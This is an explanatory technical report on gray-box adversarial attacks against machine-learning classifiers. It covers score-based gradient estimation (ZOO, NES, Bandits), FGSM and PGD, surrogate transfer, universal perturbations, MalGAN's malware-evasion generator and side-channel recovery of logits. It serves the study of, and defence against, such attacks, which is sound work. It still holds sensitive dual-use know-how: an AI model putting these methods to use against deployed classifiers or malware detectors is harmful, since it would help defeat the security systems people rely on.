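# Gray-box attacks on machine-learning models: confidence scores, feature representations and perturbation generators

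## What are adversarial perturbations, scores and features?

In a gray-box attack, someone tries to make a machine-learning model err. The attacker cannot read the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) but sees more than its final answer. They may see the confidence score that the model returns for each possible answer, or the intermediate numbers from which it computes those scores. Researchers disagree about which attacks count as gray-box, but they share a vocabulary. In most of these attacks, the attacker tries to carry out, without the weights, a procedure that an insider could run directly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier under attack is called the target model.

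### Small changes that cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 and dates the first effective method for attacking neural networks to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

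The original image x is a list of n numbers, with one entry per pixel and color. Its correct class is y, and the perturbation δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The attacker submits x + δ to the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns x + δ to any class other than y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns it to a particular class t, chosen in advance. For example, if x shows a stop sign and t is "yield sign", the answer "speed limit sign" counts as a success only for an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks are harder, so success rates for the two kinds can't be compared directly.

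The attacker also has to keep δ small. Most papers set a perturbation budget ε and require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars stand for a norm, a measure of overall size. Two norms dominate:

- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when many pixels each change a little.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|). A budget in this norm lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.

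An L∞ or L2 budget has to be read against the scale of the pixel values. Some papers record these from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 10 on the first scale is about 0.039 on the second. There is also no simple conversion between budgets in different norms. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and changing each of them by 10 gives an L∞ size of 10 and an L2 length of about 3,880. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in both norms, though hardly anyone would spot it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms but acknowledged that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. They searched for the smallest δ that works instead of setting a fixed budget. Papers that take this approach report the average size of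 the change alongside the success rate.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small perturbations can be enough. Suppose a model's score is w·x, the sum of the image's entries, each multiplied by a weight. The perturbation then changes the score by w·δ. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker raises the score most by moving every entry by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of entries, so the same budget has a larger effect on larger images. With 150,528 entries, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255 (one step of an 8-bit pixel), the score moves by about 5.9. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough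 to linear for the same method to work, and their experiments supported this.

### From image to label

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers. The output of an intermediate layer is called a feature representation of the image. Early layers produce representations close to the pixel values, while later layers emphasize whatever helps separate the classes. Some services return a feature representation to customers, for example so that they can search for similar images. A representation returned this way is called an embedding.

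The last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

The label is the class with the largest probability. Suppose a classifier with three classes computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for a photograph of a cat. The exponentials of these logits add up to 11.212, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities.

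| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.659 | −0.417 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.242 | −1.417 |
| Car | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.099 | −2.317 |

An attacker who sees only the label gets "cat" before and after a small change to the image, and learns almost nothing. If the probability of "cat" slips from 0.659 to 0.655, the attacker knows that the change helped. "Confidence score" covers logits and probabilities alike, and for an attacker the two are nearly interchangeable. The natural logarithm of pᵢ is zᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. That second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

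log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the example, −0.417 − (−1.417) = 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. In *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this identity to replace logits with log-probabilities in an attack that had previously required access to the network's internals. A full probability vector determines the logits up to a constant common to all of them, which doesn't affect comparisons between classes. However, the probabilities must be reported with enough digits. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues attacked returned 1.0 for one class and 0 for the rest. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, they had to add a small constant to every probability first.

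Attackers most want to learn the margin from the scores, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The cat's margin is 1.0 in logits or log-probabilities. The classifier is wrong once the margin falls below zero, so an attack can work by minimizing a margin loss. For an untargeted attack, this loss is the margin itself, usually with a floor so that the search stops once the input is misclassified by a large enough margin. For a targeted attack, it is the highest score among classes other than the target t minus the score of t.

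Carlini and Wagner compared seven such objectives on handwritten digits, with target classes drawn at random. The margin in logits produced an adversarial example for every image, while the margin in raw probabilities did so for 44% to 74%, depending on how they kept pixel values within the valid range. An attacker who receives probabilities should therefore take their logarithms first, which recovers the margin in logits.

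### Following the gradient

An attacker with full access (white-box access) can compute exactly how each pixel affects the outcome. The usual measure of the outcome is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. For the cat, it is 0.417. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both use gradients to choose their adjustments. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises.

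The chain rule splits this gradient into two parts. The first is how the loss changes with each logit. It equals pᵢ for each wrong class and pᵢ − 1 for the correct one, so it can be computed from the probabilities alone. For the cat photograph, its values are −0.341, 0.242 and 0.099. The second is how each logit changes with each pixel, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who receives scores can therefore compute the first part but has to estimate the second or use another model's instead.

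The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget could raise it more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step. In 2014 the method produced error rates of 99.9% on a simple classifier of handwritten digits and 89.4% on a stronger network, with ε at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The justification given for such a large budget was that each pixel in those images amounts to ink or no ink.

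One step overshoots when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Under an L∞ budget this means clipping any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
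4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, and perhaps try again from another random start.

Each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this method from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From these results, which covered only two datasets of small images, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the method as the standard benchmark for judging defenses.

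### Surrogates, transfer and distillation

An attacker without the target's weights can run the same procedure on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker fully controls. The surrogate may be a public model, or one that the attacker trains on similar data or on the target's own answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) asked the target to label a small set of images and trained a surrogate on the result. They then shifted each image in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, asked for labels again and retrained. MetaMind's online classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built this way, although they had received only labels from it. The number, type and size of the surrogate's layers made relatively little difference.

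Such an attack depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example built on one model to fool another. Transfer is unrelated to "transfer learning", the reuse of a trained model for a new task. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five neural networks on separate batches of handwritten digits and found that at least 49% of the examples built on one also fooled any other. Between logistic regression models, which are much simpler, the rate was above 94%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, attribute success to how closely the surrogate resembles the target near the relevant class boundaries, and to how well the attack avoids exploiting quirks that only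 the surrogate has. Attacks are less effective without access to the target's weights. One network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against attack kept 46% accuracy on small color photographs when the attacker had full access, and 64% when the attacker had to rely on transfer.

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs or features. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it to compress large models into small ones. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. For example, a classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot. To make these small probabilities larger, they divided the logits by a "temperature" T before the softmax. At T = 5 the cat photograph's probabilities become 0.400, 0.327 and 0.273. A small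 network trained on digits in the ordinary way made 146 test errors, but only 74 when it also had to match the softened outputs of a large network, which itself made 67. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number in its last layer, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's scores for other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. An attacker's surrogate can therefore learn much more from a query answered with a full set of probabilities than from one answered with a label.

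### One perturbation for most inputs

All the perturbations so far belong to a single image. The attacker receives x, computes a δ for it, and starts again with the next image. A universal perturbation reverses the order: the attacker fixes one perturbation v first and then adds it to whatever images come along. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it by two conditions. Let f(x) be the class that the model predicts, and let x be an image drawn at random from some population, such as natural photographs. Then v is universal if

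‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − η

where η is the share of images on which the attacker will tolerate failure. The probability on the left of the second condition is the fooling rate.

Once v has been computed, an attack takes one addition per image and needs no gradients or queries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 training images, with full access to the model, and tested it on 50,000 others. With an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the fooling rates for six well-known networks ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. A v computed from only 500 images, half the number of classes, fooled one of these networks on more than 30% of unseen images. A v computed for one network also fooled the others, at rates between 39.2% and 74.0%.

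It is surprising that such a v exists, because the nearest class boundary could lie in a different direction for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that these directions are correlated, so a perturbation along a few of them moves most images across a boundary. They also noticed that the classifier put most perturbed images into a few dominant classes, even though the attack had not targeted those classes.

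A fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation v is added, whether or the not the new label is correct. An image that the model misclassifies at first and classifies correctly with v added counts as fooled, while an image that gets the same wrong label both times does not. A fooling rate of 80% is therefore a different result from an error rate of 80%, even on the same images.

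## What makes an attack gray-box?

Security researchers took their terms for an attacker's access from software testing. White-box testers can read a program's code, while black-box testers can only run it and look at the output. Gray-box access lies in between, but an attacker can have partial knowledge of a model's weights, its architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers), its training data, or a defense that its owner has placed in front of it. Researchers have used "gray-box" for nearly all of these cases.

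### Rival definitions

The US standards agency's March 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes gray-box attacks as the range between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how its developers built it but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. The taxonomy classifies score-based attacks, in which the attacker queries the target and uses the confidence scores it returns, as black-box. This is consistent with its definition of gray-box attacks, because it grades attackers by what they know beforehand and lists query access separately as a capability, whether the reply is a label or a set of scores.

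Many researchers call an attack black-box if it uses only the model's output scores, as in the title of *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) counts even raw logits as black-box information and reserves "gray-box" for an attacker who also sees the output of the model's hidden layers. Researchers who study audits of AI systems define gray-box more broadly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes sampling probabilities, along with embeddings and internal neuron activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adopts nearly the same definition for outside evaluators.

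Papers on defenses use the word differently again. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the definitions of Taran and colleagues, Zheng and Hong, and Guo and colleagues, and no two of them agree:

| Definition | Architecture | Weights | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taran and colleagues | Known | Hidden | Hidden |
| Zheng and Hong | Known | Hidden | Strategy known, parameters hidden |
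| Guo and colleagues | Known | Known | Hidden |

Li and colleagues chose the last of these. Their defense redraws each incoming image before the target classifies it. The attacker computes adversarial examples from the target's own weights but doesn't know about the redrawing. This attacker can use the target's exact gradient, which a score-based attacker can only estimate, so a defense that does well against one may do badly against the other.

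*Gray-box Adversarial Training*, by Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, defines a gray-box attack as one built on copies of a network saved during training. In one variant, the copies share the target's architecture and training procedure but have different weights. Vivek and colleagues used saved copies to test networks trained on adversarial examples. The usual test builds new examples on the finished network itself. The finished networks did much worse on examples built on early copies than on those built on late ones, so the usual test had made them look more robust than they were.

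An attacker's access can also vary by layer. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that extract information about the training data when the attacker can read the weights of only some layers. Attacks that guess whether a particular record was in the training set depended mostly on the later layers, while attacks that reconstruct inputs depended on the first ones. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced leakage about training-set membership by a factor of 17.8.

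*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a study of hidden backdoors in models, uses the loosest definition, counting as gray-box anything that is neither white-box nor black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to an investigator who has a system's logs and prompts but not its weights.

### Why there is no single scale

Some kinds of gray-box access can't be ranked against each other, even though "gray" suggests a scale from dark to light. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat each kind of information as an oracle that the attacker can consult. One oracle dominates another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second one's answers from the first one's. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. Full access to the model dominates scores, because anyone who holds the model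 can run it. Scores and architecture both fall between black-box and white-box access, but neither dominates the other, because an attacker can't compute scores from an architecture without weights or determine the architecture from a list of scores.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defense. When they compared published attacks, information about the model had by far the largest effect on success. However, some transfer attacks did almost as well by using information about the training data or procedure.

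Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, had already proposed describing attackers along several dimensions. The initials of their four dimensions spell FAIL:

- **Features:** which of the input's features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the target's learning algorithm, and so which algorithm they use for their own surrogate.
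- **Instances:** which labeled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Leverage concerns what an attacker can change more than what the attacker knows. For example, a model that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may take some of its features from several vulnerability databases. An attacker may know what those features are and still be unable to alter them. Vassilev and colleagues cite FAIL as a framework for classifying gray-box attacks, but Suciu and colleagues use "gray-box" only for the algorithm dimension, where it describes an attacker with partial information about the type of algorithm or the structure of a group of models. Suciu and colleagues also criticized earlier papers for leaving such assumptions unstated. For example, one "black-box" attacker knew the full feature representation, while another had only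 the raw data.

This report calls an attack gray-box if the attacker can't read the target's weights but receives more than a label from the target itself, such as scores for some or all classes, an embedding, or the output of an intermediate layer. This definition is close to the auditors' and includes the score-based attacks that Vassilev and colleagues call black-box. Knowing the architecture may help an attacker, but it doesn't by itself make an attack gray-box.

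### Two meanings of "knows the feature representation"

Another common gray-box assumption, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that the attacker "knows the feature representation". They are referring to fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where engineers choose which measurements to extract from a file, transaction or patient record before training a model. The attacker is assumed to know which measurements the engineers chose. Suciu and colleagues point out that security companies often rely on keeping part of the list of measurements secret. A malware detector might combine features that outsiders can guess, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score for the file.

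MalGAN, a malware generator from *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017), shows how useful it can be to know a detector's features. The detectors in the experiment reduced each program to 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program used a particular system function. The attacker knew these features but saw only the detector's verdicts, "malware" or "benign". Hu and Tan trained a surrogate model on those verdicts, then trained a generator network against the surrogate to add features that made malware look benign. The generator never removed features, because that might have broken the program. A random forest detector that had caught about 95% of the original malware caught 0.2% of the altered versions when it and the attacker had trained on the same programs, and 0.8% when they had trained on different ones.

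These figures are for altered lists of features, and Vassilev and colleagues note that such a list is difficult to turn back into a feasible real-world input. Hu and Tan called their attack black-box, but it has a gray-box element under the standards agency's criteria because the attacker knows the features. It is a label-only attack as the term is used here, since the detector returned only verdicts.

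In the other sense of the phrase, the features are the numbers that a neural network's intermediate layers compute. These numbers depend on the network's weights rather than an engineer's choices, so an attacker who knows only the input format can't work out what the layers compute from a given image. The attacker sees the numbers only if the target outputs them or someone intercepts them. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* uses "gray-box" for an attacker who sees a hidden layer's output for each piece of code submitted.

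### The target's features or a surrogate's?

When a paper describes an attack on neural network features, the features may belong to a surrogate model rather than the target. Suya and colleagues list a large group of transfer attacks that distort the features in an intermediate layer of a surrogate. The idea is that different models' intermediate features may have more in common than their final outputs, so a perturbation that disrupts one model's features may disrupt another's. These attackers have complete access to the surrogate's features but none to the target's.

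One way to tell the two kinds of attack apart is to ask whether they would still work if the target returned only labels. An attack that relies on the target's features or scores would no longer work as designed, while an attack on a surrogate's features would be unaffected. By this test, *AESOP* (2026) describes a transfer attack, although it calls its attacker gray-box. To overload a chain of models with extra computation, the attack uses public facts about the models, such as their parameter counts, and takes its gradients from a surrogate of the same family. Without a sufficiently similar surrogate, the attacker would have to query the target instead, which *AESOP* describes as slower and noisier. The "semi-whitebox" setting of AdvGAN, a perturbation generator, differs from both kinds of attack because the attacker needs full access to the target while the generator trains and none afterwards.

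### Four axes for comparing attackers

Suya and colleagues never needed the word "gray-box" for their survey. They called all 164 attacks black-box and sorted them along four axes:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can try inputs on the target and learn from the replies, or has to submit a finished adversarial example blind.
- **Granularity of the reply:** whether the target returns only a label, scores for the k most likely classes (top-k), or scores for every class.
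- **Quality of data:** whether the attacker's own data overlap completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data used to train the target.
- **Quantity of data:** whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

An attacker without query access gets no reply, so the first two axes allow four combinations. With three levels of data quality and two of quantity, there are 24 combinations in all. Suya and colleagues found no published attacks for 12 of them. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembled the target's, which Suya and colleagues thought was the most relevant case in practice. An attacker who downloads a public model also benefits indirectly from the data its developers used, so they graded such attacks by the quality of those data.

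The axes help show when a comparison is unfair, because a new attack may beat an older one only by using resources the older one lacked. In one such case, Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogate models, and the newer paper's claim to have surpassed it no longer held.

The cat photograph from the previous section shows how much each kind of reply reveals about the margin:

| Access | Reply | Margin in log-probabilities |
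|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Cat | Above 0 |
| Top-1 | Cat 0.659 | Between 0.66 and 1.35 |
| Top-2 | Cat 0.659, dog 0.242 | 1.0 |
| Full-score | Cat 0.659, dog 0.242, car 0.099 | 1.0 |

With top-1 access, the attacker knows that the other two classes share the remaining 0.341, so the runner-up's score is between half of that and all of it. With top-2 access, the attacker can compute the margin exactly, and an untargeted attack needs little else. A targeted attack also needs the target class's score, which a top-k reply probably omits if the model has thousands of classes. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for top-k replies, and their improved version of it still usually performed worse than an attack that used only labels. Their scale ends at full scores, so it doesn't cover models that return an embedding or an intermediate layer's output.

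### Where attackers get scores and features

Commercial vision services are the usual example of top-k access. In 2023, Suya and colleagues noted that Google's Cloud Vision service chose from tens of thousands of labels, too many for a customer to want a score for each, and that Clarifai's models returned scores for at most 200 classes. Some operators have to return scores because their customers use them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October 2026, presents a defense for this case that distorts the scores slightly. Commercial services also restrict the number of queries through fees and rate limits.

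Those restrictions disappear when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that hides the weights even from the machine's owner. The attacker can then query the model without limit, and Suya and colleagues suggest that it may return the full set of scores.

A target model can expose its features in two ways. An embedding service returns them as its product. In split inference, a phone or other device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. Anyone who intercepts those features sees the output of one of the target's layers.

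An attacker may also obtain scores that the owner never meant to release. A processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it is handling, and a side-channel attack infers those numbers from such measurements. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) used one to recover the logits of a handwritten-digit classifier running on a microcontroller, without needing the classifier to return even a label. They objected to calling an attack black-box if it relies on scores, since a developer can choose to return only the label.

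They aimed at the softmax function, because it has to load every logit from memory and because almost all classifiers use it, whatever their architecture. The attack had three stages:

1. On a copy of the device, they ran the classifier with known logits and recorded 1.9 million electromagnetic traces. They trained a small neural network to read the logits from these traces.
2. On the target device, they submitted the same image several times and recorded the emissions. Five traces were enough to recover all ten logits. A simpler statistical method recovered only about 66% on average after 11 traces.
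3. They passed the recovered logits to an existing score-based attack, which adjusted the image. They then repeated the measurements on the new image.

Coqueret and colleagues compared this with building adversarial examples on a surrogate, which they had given the same architecture as the target:

| Method | Examples that fooled the target | Average L2 size | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered logits | 100% | 7.54 | 1.9 million |
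| Surrogate | 56.61% | 5.80 | 6,000 |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the score-based attack works directly on the target, so any adversarial example it finds fools the target by definition. Coqueret and colleagues acknowledge that the attack sometimes finds none within 10,000 steps. Nearly all of the 1.9 million requests went into the first stage, which an attacker wouldn't have to repeat in full for another model running on the same hardware and software. Producing a single adversarial example could still take up to 50,000 traces from the target.

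The attacker also needs physical access to the target, a copy of the device, and knowledge of the software that runs the network. Coqueret and colleagues made measurement easier by adding a signal to mark the start and end of the softmax, though they didn't think an attacker would have trouble locating it without one. They left a comparison with label-only attacks for later work, so their experiment doesn't show whether recovering the logits is worth the effort when the device already displays its answer. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to language models on small devices, using emissions from the final layer to recover the text a model produces.

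## How do confidence scores replace gradients?

An attacker with full access can calculate how each pixel affects the outcome. An attacker who sees only scores can find out by experiment: change the image slightly, submit it, and check how far the score moves. Let S(x) be the number that the attacker wants to raise, computed from the target's reply to the image x. For an untargeted attack, S might be the cross-entropy loss, or the margin with its sign reversed. For a targeted attack, it might be the log-probability of the target class. Suppose the attacker moves the image a small distance η in a direction u, a list of n numbers with one for each entry of the image. Then

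[S(x + ηu) − S(x)] / η ≈ u · ∇S(x)

The right-hand side is the slope of S along u, which equals the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of u. The attacker learns from its sign whether the change helped and from its size by how much.

The cat photograph from the first section has a margin of 1.0 in logits. If a small change lowers the margin to 0.98 and the score stays roughly linear, the attacker can expect to reach the class boundary after about 50 such changes. The label doesn't show this progress because it stays the same until the image crosses the boundary.

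Some attackers combine many of these measurements into an estimate of the gradient, then run projected gradient descent as if it were exact. Others use random search, which tries one change after another and keeps those that improve the score. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation works better for making the perturbation as small as possible, while random search tends to work better under a fixed budget, especially in the L∞ norm. Random search also works on models that have no gradient to estimate.

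### One pixel at a time

The most direct approach is to measure the slope for each entry of the image separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (short for "zeroth-order optimization"), raised a single entry by a small amount h, lowered it by the same amount, and compared the two scores:

gᵢ ≈ [S(x + heᵢ) − S(x − heᵢ)] / (2h)

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and h was 0.0001. Measuring on both sides cancels the effect of the score's curvature, so the error shrinks in proportion to h² instead of h. But with h this small, the two scores differ very little, so the method needs scores reported to many digits.

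The drawback of this method is the number of queries it needs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so at two queries per entry, one full gradient estimate takes 301,056 queries. Inception-v3, a well-known classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and would need 536,406. Chen and colleagues put the time for one query to a model of that size at tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Even at 10 milliseconds per query, 301,056 queries take about 50 minutes, for one step of an attack that may need hundreds. One-sided measurements would halve the number of queries, because they can all share the score of the unchanged image, but they are less accurate.

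Chen and colleagues therefore never computed a full gradient. In each round they picked 128 entries, measured their slopes with 256 queries, and moved only those entries. On large images, they looked for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the whole image, which reduced the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If progress stalled, they could switch to a finer grid and concentrate on the regions that had changed most. Like Carlini and Wagner, they minimized a margin loss together with the L2 size of the perturbation, but they used log-probabilities instead of logits.

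ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded every time on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Its perturbations were on average 1% larger on digits and 11% larger on photographs than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had full access to the model. ZOO took 3.4 minutes per photograph, compared with 0.2 for their attack. Attacks on a surrogate trained from the target's answers fooled the target at most 40.6% of the time on digits and 76.1% on photographs. Against Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with a limit of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. Its perturbations were about three times as large as those found with full access.

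A targeted attack by Chen and colleagues shows that scores can guide a search long before the label becomes useful. They took a photograph that Inception-v3 classified as a bagel with 97% confidence and tried to make the model classify it as a grand piano, which started with a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Until then, "grand piano" had never been the top answer, so an attacker who could see only the top label would have seen no sign of progress. In the end, the probability of "grand piano" was only slightly above 0.6%, but that of "bagel" had fallen to about the same level. Another run, which searched a large space from the start instead of beginning with a coarse grid, had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

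### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every pixel at once, in random directions. They borrowed a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES), which replaces S(x) with its average over a cloud of noisy copies of the image:

F(x) = E[S(x + ηu)]

E denotes the average over random directions u, whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). If η is small and S is smooth, F and S have almost the same gradient. The advantage of F is that an attacker can obtain its gradient from values of S alone:

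1. Write θ = x + ηu for a noisy copy. The probability density of θ is proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖² / (2η²)).
2. Moving x shifts the cloud, which makes some copies more likely and others less so. The score S(θ) of any particular copy stays the same.
3. Differentiating the density with respect to x multiplies it by (θ − x)/η², which equals u/η. The gradient of the average is therefore ∇F(x) = E[S(x + ηu) u] / η.
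4. The direction −u is exactly as likely as u. Averaging the formula over the two gives ∇F(x) = E[(S(x + ηu) − S(x − ηu)) u / (2η)].

The last step matters in practice because both scores contain the large common value S(x), which would otherwise obscure the small difference between them. The attacker draws q directions, queries the model twice for each, and averages the q results.

A score with two entries shows how this works. Let S(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, so that the true gradient is (3, −1), and use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1):

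| Direction u | Slope along u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | (4, −4) |
| Average | | (3, −1) |

The average is exact because the two directions are at right angles and together cover the plane. It took four queries, as many as measuring the two entries one by one, so an attacker saves queries only by stopping early. The first result alone, (2, 2), has the wrong sign for the second entry, but a step in that direction still raises S, because 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. In general, if the true gradient is g, each result is (u · g)u, and the slope of S in that direction is (u · g)², which is never negative. An attacker can therefore start moving after a single pair of queries, with little risk of lowering S.

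Such a direction is very imprecise in a large image. For a linear score, the expected squared error of the average is (n + 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient, where n is the number of entries in the image and q is the number of random directions. Keeping the same relative error on an image with ten times as many entries therefore takes ten times as many queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient for Inception-v3 from 50 queries, using 25 random directions and their opposites. With 268,203 entries, the expected squared error is more than 10,000 times the squared length of the gradient, and the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 89.4 degrees.

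The attack still works because the errors in successive estimates are independent and partly cancel over many steps, while the small component along the true gradient keeps adding up. An attack can also succeed with a very inaccurate gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this in *Prior Convictions* by giving the fast gradient sign method the correct sign for a random 20% of an image's entries and random signs for the rest. A single step with an L∞ budget of 0.05, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, still caused errors on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

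Ilyas and colleagues originally tested NES with the same budget in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images and randomly chosen target classes. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 gradient estimates. ZOO's coordinate-wise method would need over 500,000 queries to estimate a single full gradient. The image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million-query attack would cost $2,400. At that rate, the median NES attack would cost about $28.

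### Using what is known about the gradient

Each pair of queries gives the attacker one linear equation about the gradient. With 25 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the replies. The usual choice is the shortest one that fits, called the minimum-norm least-squares solution. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES gives almost the same answer, and that no estimator does better if the attacker knows nothing else about the gradient. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires prior knowledge, and they identified two kinds.

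Gradients change slowly during an attack. The cosine of the angle between the gradients at successive steps was typically about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradients. When Ilyas and colleagues averaged the gradient over square tiles of pixels, the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original. Estimating one value per k-by-k tile reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

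They built both into an attack called Bandits, named after a type of decision problem in which a player learns only the payoff of the action they chose. It keeps a running guess v of the gradient and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one value per tile.
2. Query the target at x + η(v + ζu) and x + η(v − ζu), where ζ sets how far to explore around the current guess.
3. Shift v toward whichever of the two raised the score more, in proportion to the difference.
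4. Move the image along v, and keep v for the next round.

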